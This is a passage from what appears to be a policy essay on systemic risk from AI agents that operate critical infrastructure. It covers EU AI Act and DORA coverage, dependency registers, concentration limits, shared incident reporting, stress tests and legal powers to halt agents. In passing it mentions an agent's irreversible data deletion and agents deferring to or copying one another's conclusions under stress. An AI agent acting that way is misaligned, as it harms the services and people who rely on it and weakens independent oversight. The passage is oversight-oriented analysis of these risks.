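The first conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action in time. This fits the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but Railway's 48-hour delay has since made the same command reversible. Nagaraj and Lee could fairly call such a delay prevention, but it protects customers without anyone using a different model. Their numbers are also illustrative and don't establish how much dependence is too much.

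Limits on shared models may not be enough, either. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents on different models can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. During an outage, for example, agents might rely more on what other agents have written in a shared incident record.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The EU AI Act will regulate some AI in critical infrastructure, but those rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, which will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

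Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If replacing an agent's model does not count as a significant change, an agent installed in 2026 could become far more capable without ever falling under the rules.

Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

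The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". It excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as automation, efficiency or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that restarts servers for an online shop would presumably not count as a safety component, but one that keeps a water company's pumps running probably would.

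The harder cases are agents that are dangerous only when many fail at once. If an agent fails at one small heating network, crews from neighbouring networks can help and perhaps nobody is in danger, but many people could be if the same agent fails at every network in January. The definition refers to the failure of a system, not to hundreds of copies failing at the same time, so a supplier could reasonably conclude that its agent isn't covered.

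Supervision is also divided by country. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but the amendment leaves those in critical infrastructure to national authorities. These authorities know their own power grids better, but if one agent causes trouble in five countries, each authority may see what looks like an isolated fault. Suppliers of such systems will also assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

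The Act's rules for models apply more directly to shared flaws. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But a developer may know little about what its customers' agents have permission to change.

Financial regulators supervise some shared suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the EU's securities regulator, explains that supervisors used these registers to identify suppliers the sector depends on. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the criteria include the effect of a large-scale failure at the supplier and how concentrated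 reliance on it is.

On November 18, 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers to financial firms. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports plans for about 30 supervisory staff, fewer than two per supplier. The European authorities can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service, which could itself disrupt those firms.

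The UK has had comparable rules since January 2025. Suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical to finance must test their resilience and report major incidents to regulators and the firms they serve. Both systems cover only finance, so a model provider could become essential to hospitals and water companies without being important enough to banks to qualify.

Other governments have mostly issued advice. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary standards for secure and compatible agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. Like the five-country guidance on agents, it mainly advises individual organisations on how to limit and supervise their own agents.

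China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Separate rules from November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Such fast reporting could help the authorities notice simultaneous failures, although these rules are not specific to agents.

### A register of dependencies and limits on concentration

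DORA's registers show that regulators can map shared dependencies across thousands of firms. A register for agents would need to list each agent's model, cloud region and identity service. It would also need to list what the agent has permission to change, because an agent that can shut down pumps adds much more risk than one that only summarises logs.

The register would have to cover several layers. Suppose three model providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's hospitals. The chance that two hospitals picked at random use the same provider is

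0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

If the largest model provider serves half the hospitals and uses one cloud company, while two smaller providers serve the rest and share another, two hospitals picked at random have a 50% chance (0.5² + 0.5²) of depending on the same cloud company. A list of model providers alone would make the hospitals look more independent than they are.

Confidentiality is a serious objection, because an attacker could also use a complete register to choose which supplier to target. Regulators could reduce this danger by keeping the company-level data separate and publishing only totals. Cost is a problem mainly for small companies, which may not know what their vendors' products run on. Making each vendor disclose this once would be cheaper than having every customer investigate.

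Even a complete register would miss some risks. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until a company uses them together. A register can show where to look for such risks, but someone still has to test for them.

With a register, regulators could also limit concentration, for example by capping any provider's share of the agents that control essential services. Suppose 100 companies that all use one provider are split equally among four, and harm grows with the square of the number of companies that fail together. If the providers fail independently, expected harm falls by three quarters, because 4 × 25² is a quarter of 100². If half of each provider's risk comes from causes that affect all four, such as a shared cloud or a mistake that all their models make, expected harm falls by only 37.5%.

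A cap would also force some companies to use a more expensive or less capable model, and a weaker model may make more mistakes. Requiring companies to show that they can switch providers, or run the service without agents, seems a better first step. It protects against a long outage at the provider while letting companies choose the model they consider best. It does little against a bad decision that every agent carries out within seconds, so a cap may still be justified for the most dangerous permissions.

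Rules meant to control large suppliers can also strengthen them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a supplier with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Customers may also treat official designation as a mark of quality. Under DORA, suppliers that regulators haven't designated can apply for designation, which suggests that lawmakers expected some to see an advantage in it. Regulators could avoid part of this problem by basing duties on how much customers depend on a supplier, so that a small newcomer has few duties at first.

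### Reporting incidents across companies

Reporting across companies can reveal a fault that no company would recognise by itself. Suppose agents make an average of one wrong deletion a year at each of 200 companies, or about four a week in total. A model update then makes such deletions ten times as frequent. In the first week after the update, about four out of five companies have none, and the rest may put theirs down to bad luck. But an organisation that receives all the reports sees about 40 deletions instead of four and can warn everyone.

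For this to work, companies would have to report minor failures as well as disasters. Reid and colleagues find that companies currently keep most minor failures private. The reports would also need to include the model version and the time of the error, or nobody could connect the error to an update. Ideally, companies would also report how many actions their agents took, since errors can rise simply because agents are doing more work.

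The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will set a much higher threshold once it applies. For infrastructure, it covers a "serious and irreversible disruption". An outage that engineers repair after fifteen hours might not qualify, and a deletion that someone stops in time certainly would not. Europe's general cybersecurity rules already require reports of many serious outages, whether or not AI caused them, but they also leave out most small errors.

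Companies have good reasons to stay silent, since a report could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976 and shares them only after removing names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. A similar body for AI agents could accept reports without deciding who was at fault.

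Companies may also be able to share patterns without sharing the underlying data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that banks use for payment messages, 13 banks improved fraud detection together without exchanging customer data. Those banks all wanted to catch the same criminals, but a model provider may be less willing to share evidence that its own product causes accidents.

### Stress tests, joint exercises and audits

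In a financial stress test, supervisors give every bank the same imagined crisis and check whether each one would survive. A stress test for AI agents could use a failed cloud region, a false status message, or the loss of a model provider for three days.

The important step would be adding up the companies' responses. Suppose 40 companies each plan to move 5 units of work to a second cloud region if the first one fails. That region has 100 units to spare, so each company's plan passes when tested alone. Together, the companies need 200 units, so the plan fails for half of them. No company can discover this without knowing the others' plans.

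Supervisors can also run what Nagaraj and Lee call a reverse stress test. They would start with an unacceptable outcome, such as a city without water for a week, and ask what combination of failures could cause it. This helps when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which Nagaraj and Lee consider normal with agents.

Written plans may not match what the agents would do. To check, companies would need joint exercises in which their agents run together in a copy of the shared system. Reid and colleagues argue that no company can do this alone, because it can't accurately simulate other companies' agents. Such exercises are expensive, and companies may not want competitors to learn how their agents behave. A neutral host could run the agents and give each company only its own results and the overall outcome.

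Audits of correlated behaviour would be simpler. A public laboratory could give the leading models the same few hundred infrastructure faults and measure how often they choose the same harmful action. This would not require any company's data and would fill a gap, since existing measurements of correlation come mostly from general test questions. The laboratory should also let the models see one another's conclusions in some of the tests, because agents that make different mistakes when working alone may still copy each other.

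The results of these tests would age quickly, because a new model can invalidate an audit within months and other companies' agents change too. Audits would probably have to be part of each major model release, whereas large exercises might be practical only once a year. Common tests could also make companies more alike. If a regulator approves one company's recovery plan, the easiest way for the others to pass is to copy it, and any flaw in the plan would then affect every company that copied it.

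### The power to order a halt

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check whether the fall reflects real news.

A halt can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, as many investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators then suspended the rule.

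Halting agents is riskier than halting trade, because investors still own their shares while the exchange is closed, but a service may stop working if nobody is running it. An agent may have moved all of a website's traffic to one server just before the halt, or it may be the only thing adding capacity as demand rises. A good halt would therefore leave services running and stop only certain changes, such as deletions and new permissions, which can nearly always wait. Agents could still restart failed servers, which is often urgent, and would need to finish or reverse any change they had already begun.

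Suppose halting the agents costs $10 million in delayed work and would prevent a $500 million cascade if the alarm is real. Halting is worthwhile if at least 2% of alarms are real. But if every halt also has a 5% chance of causing a $500 million outage, its expected cost rises to $35 million, and at least 7% of alarms must be real to justify it. Regular trial halts on a small part of the system could lower that 5% chance, and companies would learn which of their services cannot yet run without agents.

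It is also unclear who could order a general halt. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through several platforms, and that the operators have no forum for acting together. Anyone who ordered a halt might face claims from companies that lost business because of it. Governments can sometimes force a provider to act, but when the US government did so in June, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer. Once essential services depend on such models, a well-designed halt would have to avoid cutting off every customer.

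A law could specify in advance who may order a halt, which actions it covers and how soon it expires, and could protect people who give or follow the order in good faith. If the halt expired automatically after an hour, for example, a false alarm would do less damage and someone would have to justify any extension. Attackers would try to trigger the halt, so more than one organisation should have to confirm it. Confirmation takes time, so only limits already built into each company's systems would act soon enough against a failure that spreads within seconds.
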